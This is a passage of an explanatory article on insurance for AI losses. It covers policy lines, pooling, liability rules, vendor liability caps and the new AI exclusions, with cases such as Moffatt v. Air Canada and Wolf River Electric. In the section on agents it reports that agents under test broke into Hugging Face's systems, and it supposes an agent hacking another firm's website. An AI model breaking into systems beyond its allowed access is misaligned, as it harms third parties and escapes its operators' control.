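# Insurance for AI risk and insurers as private regulators

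## How insurance works and who is insured against AI losses

Insurance for AI risk covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause or help to cause, such as when a chatbot misinforms a customer, a self-driving car hits a cyclist, or someone commits fraud with a faked video. Some of this coverage comes from ordinary business policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent AI coverage. Some comes from newer, smaller products that name AI losses and state when the insurer will pay, which is known as affirmative AI coverage. Since 2025, many large insurers in the United States have drafted clauses that would exclude AI losses from their standard policies.

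AI insurance matters beyond the insurance trade because insurers can set conditions on the people they cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI use, on the ground that for many businesses an uninsured activity is effectively forbidden. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the same paper describes the leading AI companies doing business with far less cover than the claims against them. The description fits ordinary suppliers better, because their customers may refuse to sign a contract until they see proof of insurance.

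### One policy from application to claim

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop adds a chatbot to its website to write installation guides for customers. The sums in this example are invented.

The shop's owner goes to a broker, who helps her fill in an application: turnover, staff, past claims, perhaps a question about AI. The broker sends it to several insurers. At each one, an underwriter decides whether to take the risk, on what conditions and at what price. The underwriter might accept the shop as it is, refuse it, or accept it only if a member of staff checks each guide before a customer sees it. In practice, underwriters often give AI little scrutiny. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms in London's specialist insurance market. The survey found that insurers collect little data on their customers' use of AI and cannot always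 tell whether a customer uses it.

One insurer offers the shop a one-year policy for a premium, or price, of $8,000. The insurer will pay at most $1 million for any one accident, which is the policy's limit. The shop pays the first $10,000 of any loss itself, which is called the retention or deductible.

Four months later, a customer follows one of the chatbot's guides, connects a dishwasher wrongly and floods his flat and the one below. He sues the shop for $300,000. The owner notifies the insurer, and a claims handler checks the facts against the policy's terms on who is covered, for what kind of harm, in which period and with which exclusions.

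Most American general liability policies give the insurer a duty to defend, which means it must hire and pay lawyers for the policyholder. The duty normally arises from what the plaintiff alleges, before anything is proved, so even a hopeless lawsuit costs the insurer money. General liability policies usually cover legal fees in addition to the policy limit, but many professional liability policies count them against the limit, so a long case leaves less for the victim.

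The parties settle for $250,000. The shop pays its $10,000 and the insurer pays the other $240,000. If a court had awarded $1.4 million, the insurer would have paid only up to its limit, and the shop would have had to pay roughly $400,000 itself.

The insurer also buys insurance, called reinsurance, from another company. This reinsurer might cover the part of any single loss above $500,000. The settlement is below that threshold, but after a $1.4 million judgment the reinsurer would have paid half of the insurer's $1 million share. The shop owner would probably never learn the reinsurer's name, but it may still affect what cover she can buy, because an insurer hesitates to sell cover that its reinsurer will not support.

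When the policy expires at the end of the year, the insurer can raise the premium, decline to renew, or renew with an endorsement, an added clause that widens or narrows the standard coverage. AI exclusions reach most policyholders at renewal.

### Types of cover

The flooded customer's lawsuit is a third-party loss, in which someone outside the contract makes a claim against the policyholder and the insurer handles it. If the chatbot had wiped the shop's own order records, the cost of restoring them would have been a first-party loss, which falls directly on the policyholder. One AI failure can cause both kinds of loss, and a policy may cover only one.

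Policies also differ in what must happen during the policy year. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during that year, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during that year, usually only if the mistake happened after a date set in the contract. Suppose a consultant relies on a faulty AI analysis in 2025 and the client sues in 2027. If the consultant has claims-made cover, the 2027 policy applies. If the insurer has added an AI exclusion by then, the consultant may have no cover for work done before the exclusion existed. An occurrence policy is safer in this respect, because an exclusion added in 2027 doesn't affect cover for harm suffered in 2025.

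Businesses buy these policies in separate "lines". The table lists the lines that matter most for AI, with the usual timing rule for each and an example of a loss that would fall under it if the insurer had not excluded AI. HSB, a subsidiary of the German reinsurer Munich Re, uses the slip hazard scenario to illustrate its own AI product, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The other examples are simple hypotheticals.

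| Line | What it covers | Usual timing rule | An AI loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability (CGL) | Injury, property damage and certain publishing and advertising claims by others | Occurrence | A visitor falls after an AI-managed heating and cooling system creates a slip hazard |
| Product liability (in the US, often part of CGL) | Injury or damage that goods cause after sale | Occurrence | The AI controller in a boiler overheats it and starts a fire |
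| Errors and omissions (E&O) | Financial harm to clients from faulty professional or technology services | Claims-made | An accountant's AI tool miscalculates a client's tax and the client pays a penalty |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems, both the policyholder's costs and others' claims | Claims-made for others' claims; discovery of the incident for own costs | An AI assistant with access to customer records discloses them to a stranger |
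| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Claims-made | Shareholders sue directors who exaggerated what the company's AI could do |
| Motor | Injury and damage from vehicles, often including the policyholder's own vehicle | Occurrence | A self-driving taxi hits a cyclist |

Theft of the policyholder's own money mostly falls outside all six. Covering it requires a crime policy, which most businesses do not carry, according to CSIS.

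### Why pooling works

An insurer cannot know which shop will flood a customer's flat, but it does not need to if it insures enough shops. If each policyholder has a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss in any year, independent of the others, the average loss is $1,000 per policyholder per year.

With 100 policyholders, the insurer collects $100,000 to cover losses and expects one claim. More than a third of years have no claims, but about one in thirteen has three or more, which cost at least three times what the insurer collected. With 10,000 policyholders, it collects $10 million and expects 100 claims. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread around that average, is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of policyholders and *p* is the chance of a claim, or about 10 here. The number of claims will be between 80 and 120 in about 95 years out of 100, so a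 bad year costs the insurer perhaps $12 million, compared with the $10 million it collected.

A larger pool makes the total loss more predictable without making any policyholder safer, because the spread of the total grows only with the square root of the number of policyholders, while premiums grow in proportion to that number. The insurer can therefore hold a modest capital reserve for bad years and charge each policyholder a little over $1,000, using the amount above $1,000 to pay for staff, commissions and a return on that capital. This depends on losses being independent, which they are not if thousands of policyholders build on the same general-purpose AI model (a foundation model) and that model has a flaw.

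For pooling to work, the insurer must also be able to judge its policyholders' risks, and two old problems make this harder. One is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a shop with full cover for its chatbot's mistakes has less reason to pay a person to check the installation guides.

Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest buyers want insurance most and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. If every shop pays the same premium, the careful ones may decide it is poor value and leave, which raises the average claim among those that stay.

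A retention partly addresses moral hazard, since the policyholder keeps some of the loss. It does less about adverse selection. To address that, the underwriter has to find out which shops check their guides, and the Lloyd's survey suggests that few underwriters yet do this for AI.

### The parties

Frontier developers and deployers both buy insurance against AI losses. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Deployers use an AI system in their own business, often one they bought from another company. There are only a handful of frontier developers and an enormous number of deployers, so most of the policies belong to companies that have never trained a model. A company can be both. Google, for example, trains models and also uses them in its search engine. The biggest technology companies also insure themselves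 through captives, which are insurance companies they own. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have insured some of their cyber and platform liability this way.

An injured third party, such as a passenger, a pedestrian or a slandered business, did not sign the policy and has no say in its limit or exclusions. The victim usually has to establish a claim against the policyholder before the insurer owes anything. Yet if the policyholder is a small company, the limit can determine whether the victim receives any money.

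A broker arranges insurance between the buyer and the insurer, and normally acts for the buyer. Aon, one of the largest brokers, arranged OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks. Insurers are also called carriers, and the large American ones include AIG, Chubb and Travelers. Insurers can in turn buy insurance from reinsurers such as Munich Re and Swiss Re.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) and state insurance commissioners also shape policy wording. Most American insurers take their standard policies from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, so a new ISO clause can spread through the market within a renewal season or two. Individual states regulate most US insurance, and each has a commissioner whose office reviews the forms that ordinary insurers want to use. Commissioners oversee solvency and consumer protection, but they generally don't tell insurers which risks to take on. CSIS,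 citing a report in The Information, says they approve more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI losses. Specialist insurers can also sell unusual cover through the "surplus lines" market, where most forms are exempt from this review.

### How large the losses are

The smallest of the well-known AI losses came before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the same answer, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused him the reduction, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot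 had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. He found negligent misrepresentation and on 14 February 2024 gave Air Canada 14 days to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. This loss would matter little to an insurer, because the sum is far below any normal retention for a company of that size and the airline, which was represented by an employee, probably had no large legal bill. The greater worry is that a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many customers. If 10,000 passengers had relied on this one and each lost the same sum, the damages would have come to about C$6.5 million.

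In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and afterwards sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to fraudsters in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). A police superintendent said that everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, based on public video and audio of the people copied (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). According to the city's security chief, the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, and the fake executives never interacted with the employee. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message (The Standard, *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*, 2024).

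Arup (2024) gave a higher figure of £25.4 million for the fraud and its associated costs. The transfers alone were worth about £20 million, which implies about £5 million of further expense. As of June 2024, the security chief did not count the case among those the police had solved. Arup described the incident as resolved in its accounts for the year to March 2025 and booked no further exceptional cost, according to *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*, a trade-press report in Building. The report mentions no insurance recovery.

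AI Central mistakenly lists Arup among companies whose AI systems made them liable to others. Arup had not deployed the AI; criminals used it against the firm, which lost HK$200 million of its own money. Liability insurance would not have covered this because it was a first-party loss. Such a loss belongs under a crime policy, where insurers often set a much lower limit for payments that an employee was tricked into making.

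The largest of the three figures is still only a claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, discovered in September 2024 that a Google search for its name could produce a statement that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The statement came from AI Overviews, which places AI-written summaries among Google's search results. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) goes through the four sources Google cited for the statement. One was the attorney general's announcement of a real case, which listed ten parties, none of them Wolf River.

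Wolf River says that customers left because of it, and names one who cancelled a $150,000 contract. In March 2025 the company put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million. By June it estimated the total at $110 million to $210 million, so the "over $110 million" often cited in accounts of the case is the low end of the plaintiff's own range. No court has awarded any of it. The most recent ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reproduces in part, decided only where the case will be heard. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had asked too late to move it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, considers the claim considerably stronger than earlier AI libel suits, since Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business.

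A defamation claim of this kind is a third-party claim, and CGL policies normally cover defamation along with other publishing claims. The standard form excludes companies whose business is internet search, so Google could not rely on an ordinary CGL policy. A furniture maker could rely on one if its chatbot falsely said that a competitor had been sued, unless its insurer had added an AI exclusion at the last renewal.

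## How liability law shapes what AI insurance is bought and sold

Nearly all third-party cover depends on the policyholder's liability to others. A furniture maker, for example, needs cover for what its chatbot says about competitors only because those competitors can sue. If they could not, they would still lose customers because of a false statement, but the furniture maker would owe them nothing and would have nothing to insure. First-party cover does not depend on anyone's liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers pay 90 percent of the money that victims receive through tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Trout, who works for AIUC, a company that sells AI insurance, argues that insurers can influence an activity only as far as the law makes people liable for it.

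Liability creates demand for AI insurance, but it can also discourage insurers from offering it. CSIS links insurers' retreat from AI to a surge in lawsuits. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted a 978 percent rise in cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The rise was from a small base, and a lawsuit does not establish liability. But an insurer with a duty to defend pays for lawyers even if the policyholder wins, and it has few decided cases to help it predict how the rest will end.

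### Strict liability, negligence and the premium

Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a dog owner who has to pay when the dog gets through a fence and damages a neighbour's car. American frontier AI developers are already subject to the negligence rule. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, they may owe damages if they carelessly develop, store or release a system that injures people or damages property.

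A deployer whose AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm faces expected damages of $100,000 a year under strict liability. Under negligence, with a 30 percent chance that a court finds fault, expected damages fall to $30,000 a year.

The insurer also pays defence costs, which are probably higher under negligence because both sides hire experts to argue about what a careful company would have done. Suppose an average case costs $1 million to defend under negligence and $400,000 under strict liability (both figures are invented). The table shows an average year for an insurer that covers 1,000 such deployers in full, leaving out its expenses and profit.

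| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents for which the deployer owes damages | 3 | 10 |
| Damages | $30 million | $100 million |
| Defence costs | $10 million | $4 million |
| Total cost to the insurer | $40 million | $104 million |
| Cost per deployer | $40,000 | $104,000 |

The accidents cause $100 million of harm under both rules. Under negligence, the victims, or the health and property insurers that cover them, bear $70 million of it, so the choice of rule partly determines whose insurance pays.

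A deployer under the strict rule has more reason to buy cover, and an insurer can sell it profitably if it charges enough. Uncertainty about how often courts will find fault is a harder problem for the insurer than a high expected cost. Suppose no court has yet ruled on this kind of system, and the insurer thinks judges will find fault in either 10 percent or 50 percent of cases, with equal probability. The average is still 30 percent, but the damages in an average year will be either $10 million or $50 million. Insuring more deployers doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the same precedents apply to all of them. The insurer can charge as if the worse case were true, charge for the extra capital it must hold, or exclude AI altogether.

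Given these numbers, an insurer might well prefer strict liability, which costs more but is easier to price. Trout also thinks no-fault rules suit insurance better, because they leave lawyers less room to argue a company out of liability. But strict liability still leaves disputes about what caused the harm and how much is owed for it, and with a new technology those may be as hard to predict as fault.

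### When the rule changes after the sale

Suppose the insurer sells its 1,000 policies at $40,000 each, and an appeal court then holds deployers strictly liable. The insurer has collected $40 million and now expects to pay $104 million, although the AI systems are no more dangerous than before. New statutes usually apply only to later events, while court rulings usually also apply to pending cases, including those over accidents from earlier years. An unexpected ruling therefore tends to cost an insurer more than an unexpected statute.

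The insurer's loss also depends on the type of policy. If it sold occurrence policies for three years and nearly all the claims from those years are still open, its shortfall could approach $192 million. With claims-made policies, it is exposed only to claims made before the policies expire. At renewal it can raise the price to $104,000 or add an exclusion, and from then on the deployers bear the cost of the change in the law.

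Smaller changes to liability law matter as well. In an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan proposes letting claimants reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a deliberate wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. Nobody knows how much this would raise the chance that a defendant has to pay. If that chance rose from 30 to 45 percent, expected damages in the example would rise by half.

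A safety statute could make the odds easier to judge. Lawfare notes that courts often treat a breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If a law required deployers to test their systems, the 30 percent would rise sharply for those that skipped the tests and probably fall for those that ran them. An underwriter could tell which group an applicant belonged to by asking for the test report.

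### What vendors' contracts leave to the deployer

Most deployers run their systems on somebody else's model, and standard contracts largely prevent them from recovering their losses from the vendor if the model is at fault. OpenAI's business terms, as CSIS quotes them, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, gives the cap as the greater of that sum and $100. Google's terms for its Gemini models also set the cap at twelve months of payments, and let Google supply the service again instead.

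Records of Anthropic's liability cap conflict. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that, with some exceptions, limits liability to the previous twelve months of fees and rules out compensation for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. Another ConductAtlas record, *Aggregate Liability Cap at Six-Month Fees or $100*, attributes the six-month period to Anthropic's "API Terms". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern the use of its API keys, which let a customer's software call the model, so the twelve-month clause is probably the one that binds a business.

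Suppose the deployer in the example pays its vendor $60,000 a year. If the vendor's model causes the whole $10 million loss, the deployer can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor and must insure or absorb the other $9.94 million. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation), but the cap on recovery still applies. The deployer's insurer therefore has to price the model's faults as if they were the deployer's own, usually without being able to inspect the model.

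The victim never agreed to the cap and can still sue the vendor directly. The cap only determines how the vendor and the deployer split the cost. This split matters most when the deployer is easier to sue, as Air Canada was for a passenger who had dealt only with the airline's website.

The main exception is intellectual property. In its *Service terms* (2026), for instance, OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's rights, subject to conditions. According to CSIS, vendors' promises do not cover bodily injury, employment discrimination, defamation, AI-driven fraud or regulatory penalties. A deployer may therefore need several policies, including an employment practices policy for a biased hiring tool, and has to check each one for an AI exclusion. CSIS reports that larger customers can't easily negotiate better terms because so few companies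 sell frontier models.

Deployers can also create gaps in their insurance coverage through their own promises. Many liability policies exclude obligations that a policyholder has only because it agreed to them in a contract. If a software company guarantees to pay for any loss from its AI assistant, its insurer may cover only ordinary negligence.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has extended strict liability to some AI losses. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts will presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, and they may presume it where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9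 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Product liability cover for AI is therefore likely to cost more in Europe. The increase should be smaller than the step from $30,000 to $100,000 in the example, because the victim still has to show a defect. The directive also drops a provision of its 1985 predecessor that let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items at no less than €70 million. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, either. An insurer that wants to cap its exposure has to do so through the policy's limit.

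The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property and data. It leaves out purely financial loss, so a European passenger in Jake Moffatt's position could not use it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Insurers still have to price fault-based claims under 27 sets of national rules.

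A large open question for chatbots in the United States is how far Section 230 applies. This 1996 federal provision protects websites from most liability for content that other people supply. It often ends a lawsuit early, which saves the insurer defence costs as well as damages. Moody's Analytics doubts that it will help AI companies as much, because they materially contribute to the content, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The statute's wording supports this view, since it does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create. An AI company can argue that a summary only repackages what others wrote. That argument seems weak against Wolf River Electric, because the attorney general's announcement that Google cited did not list the company among the parties. Until higher courts settle the question, an insurer has to allow for both a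 quick dismissal and a full trial.

Congress has not settled the liability question either. Stanton (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that federal AI legislation had largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Two Senate bills from 2025 take very different approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause, so developers would need more insurance. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information. More of the loss would fall on the professionals and their malpractice insurers.

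Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and would override some state laws on the same subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the bill preserves state common law on liability, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Insurers would gain incident reports, which they badly need, but would still face different liability rules from state to state.

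In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for rules that include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing. He argues that these rules should add to tort liability without weakening it, in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says AI companies should be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault, and that complying with the new rules should not shield them from liability. He also rejects the view that liability alone would ensure safety.

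This amounts to supporting negligence over strict liability. Under this approach, the expected cost in the example would stay at $30,000 plus defence costs, and the mandatory tests would be evidence of whether the company had been careful. An insurer could check the test results, but a company that passed every test might still lose in court. Amodei's principle concerns what AI companies owe the people they harm. Anthropic's contracts separately cap what it owes its customers, and a deployer would still have to insure any loss above that cap.

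### Fines, punitive damages and intentional harm

Companies must bear some losses themselves even when an insurer is willing to cover them, most clearly losses from intentional harm. Insurance is meant for accidents, and a company that could insure its deliberate wrongs would have little reason to avoid them. Trout writes, "Insurers will never replace the police." California law bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts, and the standard commercial general liability form excludes injury that the policyholder expected or intended.

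AI agents complicate the exclusion for harm that the policyholder expected or intended. If a company's agent hacks into another firm's website, the exclusion normally depends on the company's intent, and the company probably did not intend the break-in. If it knew that the agent had done this before and ran it again unchanged, the insurer has a better argument that the company expected the harm. Internal safety reports could therefore count against the people who receive them. According to the Hindustan Times article, David Sacks, an investor who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use such a report to deny directors and officers (D&O) cover. That risk might strengthen the voluntary safety agreement he was discussing, but it might also lead staff to put less in writing.

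Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant. American states differ on whether an insurer may pay them. New York and California forbid it, while many other states allow it, some only when a company is liable for an employee's conduct rather than its own. It is unclear whether courts would treat an AI agent like an employee for this purpose. If $4 million of the $10 million in the example were punitive damages, a deployer under New York law would have to pay that $4 million itself, however high its policy limit. Some large companies buy separate policies in Bermuda to get around these bans.

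The objection to insuring fines is that a fine does little to deter a company if an insurer pays it. Britain's financial regulator forbids the firms it supervises from insuring against its fines. Elsewhere in Europe, whether fines can be insured depends on the country and the type of fine, and many cyber policies cover them only where the law allows it. The largest fines under the EU's AI Act reach 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could owe €70 million, which insurers might be legally barred from covering. Its policy might still cover its legal fees during the investigation.

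## What existing policies cover and how insurers are excluding AI

When the law allows an insurer to pay for an AI loss, the policy's wording determines whether it must. Most standard wording predates chatbots, so much AI coverage is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses. The exclusions that insurers have filed since 2025 are much easier to count than the customers who have lost cover.

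### How old wording came to cover AI

The standard CGL policy covers injury and property damage only when they result from an accident, but it usually doesn't matter what tool was involved. If a plumber floods a flat, the insurer pays whether he misread a printed manual or followed a chatbot's instructions. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that professional indemnity (the British term for E&O), public liability, cyber and D&O policies also do not mention AI.

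Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) apply this reasoning to a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged young people to respond violently. They see the suit as an ordinary claim over a defective product and point out that CGL policies typically cover the cost of defending and settling bodily injury lawsuits.

Insurers have mostly not charged for this cover. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, concluded in February 2026 that CGL insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Many customers assume they are covered. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and published the results in October 2025. Over 60 percent of firms with more than 50 employees believed their policies already covered generative AI.

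Some policyholders may not be covered for AI losses even if their policies have no AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services, data incidents and contractual promises. For instance, a commercial general liability insurer might argue that a chatbot giving plumbing advice provides a professional service.

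In February 2026, Meta lost cover for the cost of defending lawsuits about social media addiction when a Delaware court ruled for its insurers (Insurance Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs in those lawsuits say Meta designed its products to be addictive. If a policy covers only accidents, the insurer can argue that a deliberate design choice is not an accident. The dispute did not concern AI wording, but a chatbot developer accused of designing its product to keep users talking could face the same argument.

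Silent coverage matters more as companies move from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as placing orders or changing files. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026 by AIUC and co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers, brokers and universities, concludes that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90 percent of that exposure may be in conventional policies, mainly cyber, D&O, CGL and technology E&O.

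That percentage is less surprising given how few companies have bought AI-specific insurance. Almost any loss an agent causes would fall under a conventional policy, if it fell under one at all. AIUC also has an interest in the finding, since it sells AI-specific insurance. The more important problem is that an insurer that has not noticed a risk has collected no premium for it and set aside no capital.

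Silent coverage will probably last longest where AI is only a means of committing an ordinary wrong. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions, and identifies silent exposure in crime policies, among others. If a crime policy covers payments that an employee was tricked into making, it may not matter whether the fraudster used a forged letter or a faked video.

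### The three ISO forms

In July 2025 ISO filed optional endorsements that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents, describes three of them.

CG 40 47 is the broadest exclusion. It excludes generative AI claims under both Coverage A of a CGL policy, which covers bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, which covers "personal and advertising injury", including defamation. CG 40 48 excludes them only under Coverage B. CG 35 08 applies to a separate ISO policy that covers only products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

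The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. Joseph Lam of Verisk told The Insurer that companies had used other kinds of AI for decades, and that several insurers thought generative AI posed unique risks (*AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, 2025). The definition probably leaves out a system that only predicts when to switch on a building's heating. But "responses" is vague, and an insurer might argue that a control signal is a response.

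The definition also doesn't distinguish between the policyholder's own AI and someone else's, so a shop that has never bought an AI tool could lose cover because its web designer used one. Speakers at a talk summarised in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* expect a "broad sweep" when claims arrive.

How much AI must contribute to a loss for an exclusion to apply depends on the exclusion's wording. All three forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, as Crawford (2026) notes in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*. Many American courts read that phrase as requiring only a loose causal connection, although some read it more narrowly in an exclusion than in a grant of cover. Bloomberg Law contrasts this wording with exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss, which are narrower.

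Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to calculate the load on one beam of a balcony, does the rest of the job conventionally, and the balcony later sags. If the calculation contributed to the damage, the insurer has a good argument that ISO's "arising out of" exclusion applies. If the policy excluded only claims "for" AI-generated content, the builder could answer that the claim is for a sagging balcony. The insurer Hamilton goes further than ISO by excluding claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, according to wording quoted by Policyholder Pulse. Hamilton might therefore refuse the claim even if the chatbot's calculation was correct.

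### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

W. R. Berkley wrote its AI exclusion for D&O and E&O policies and for fiduciary policies, which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", and it is not limited to generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that it also bars claims over a policyholder's failure to spot AI content from a third party, the policyholder's internal AI policies, and any breach of a legal duty over AI use. An accountant who uses no AI could therefore lack cover if a client deceives her with an AI-forged invoice.

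CSIS stresses the word "alleged" because it lets an insurer invoke the exclusion when a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved. But a plaintiff who wants the insurer's money has good reason not to mention AI. The word poses a greater risk to policyholders when AI is central to the complaint, as in a shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors exaggerated what the company's AI could do. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Carrier Management that the first court cases over AI exclusions may involve D&O and E&O policies.

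### One claim under each form

The kitchen appliance shop settled the flood claim over its chatbot's false instructions for $250,000 and paid $10,000 of that itself. Suppose its defence lawyers also cost $60,000.

| AI exclusion | Policy | What the insurer pays for the flood |
|---|---|---|
| None | CGL | $240,000 plus $60,000 in legal fees |
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Nothing |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | $240,000 plus $60,000 in legal fees |
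| CG 35 08 | Separate products policy | Nothing |
| Berkley | E&O | Nothing, though E&O policies usually exclude property damage anyway |

With CG 40 47, the shop itself pays $310,000 instead of $10,000. CG 40 48 doesn't affect cover for the flood, but it would remove cover if the chatbot had falsely called a rival installer a criminal. CG 35 08 matters only if the shop insures its products separately. It applies to the flood because ISO's wording treats instructions for using a product as part of the product.

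Berkley's exclusion matters when the loss is purely financial. Suppose the chatbot wrongly assures a café that a dishwasher meets local hygiene rules, and the café closes for a month and loses $250,000. An E&O policy that covered the shop's advice would pay $240,000 without the exclusion and nothing with it.

These results assume that everyone agrees on the facts. If the flooded customer sues over "faulty instructions" without mentioning a chatbot, an insurer using CG 40 47 may have to pay for lawyers until the chatbot's role emerges. If the customer wrongly blames the chatbot for a guide that an employee wrote, CG 40 47 would leave the settlement covered, because the flood did not arise out of generative AI. Under an exclusion with Berkley's wording, the insurer might be able to refuse coverage based on the false allegation alone.

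### Agents and the meaning of "user"

An insurer can apply an AI exclusion only if it knows that AI was involved. In September 2026 Verisk warned that AI agents could create "invisible cyber" losses, where it is hard to recognise that a cyber event was the cause (Intelligent Insurer, *AI agents could create an 'invisible cyber' challenge for insurers*, 2026). If an agent changes the settings on a factory machine and the machine catches fire, the claim may look like any other fire claim.

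Most current agents run on models that write text and code, so they fit ISO's definition of generative AI. Hamilton's definition, as Policyholder Pulse describes it, refers to systems that produce content in response to user prompts. Whether agents fit this definition is less clear, because an agent can also act on messages from another agent, and the policy may not specify whether a "user" has to be a person.

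In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a developer with Hamilton's exclusion faced a claim over a similar incident, it could argue that the exclusion did not apply because no user had prompted the harmful act. The insurer would reply that a person started the test, so the claim involved a user's prompt, however remotely. The developer would have some advantage, since American courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. Berkley's wording avoids this dispute because the developer is itself an "entity" that deployed AI. According to McMullin, no leading case had tested any of these exclusions as of July 2026.

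### Filed, approved and attached to policies

An ordinary state-regulated insurer normally adds an exclusion in three steps. The insurer files the form with a state, the state approves it or lets it take effect, and the insurer attaches it to a policy at sale or renewal. The published figures mostly describe the first two steps.

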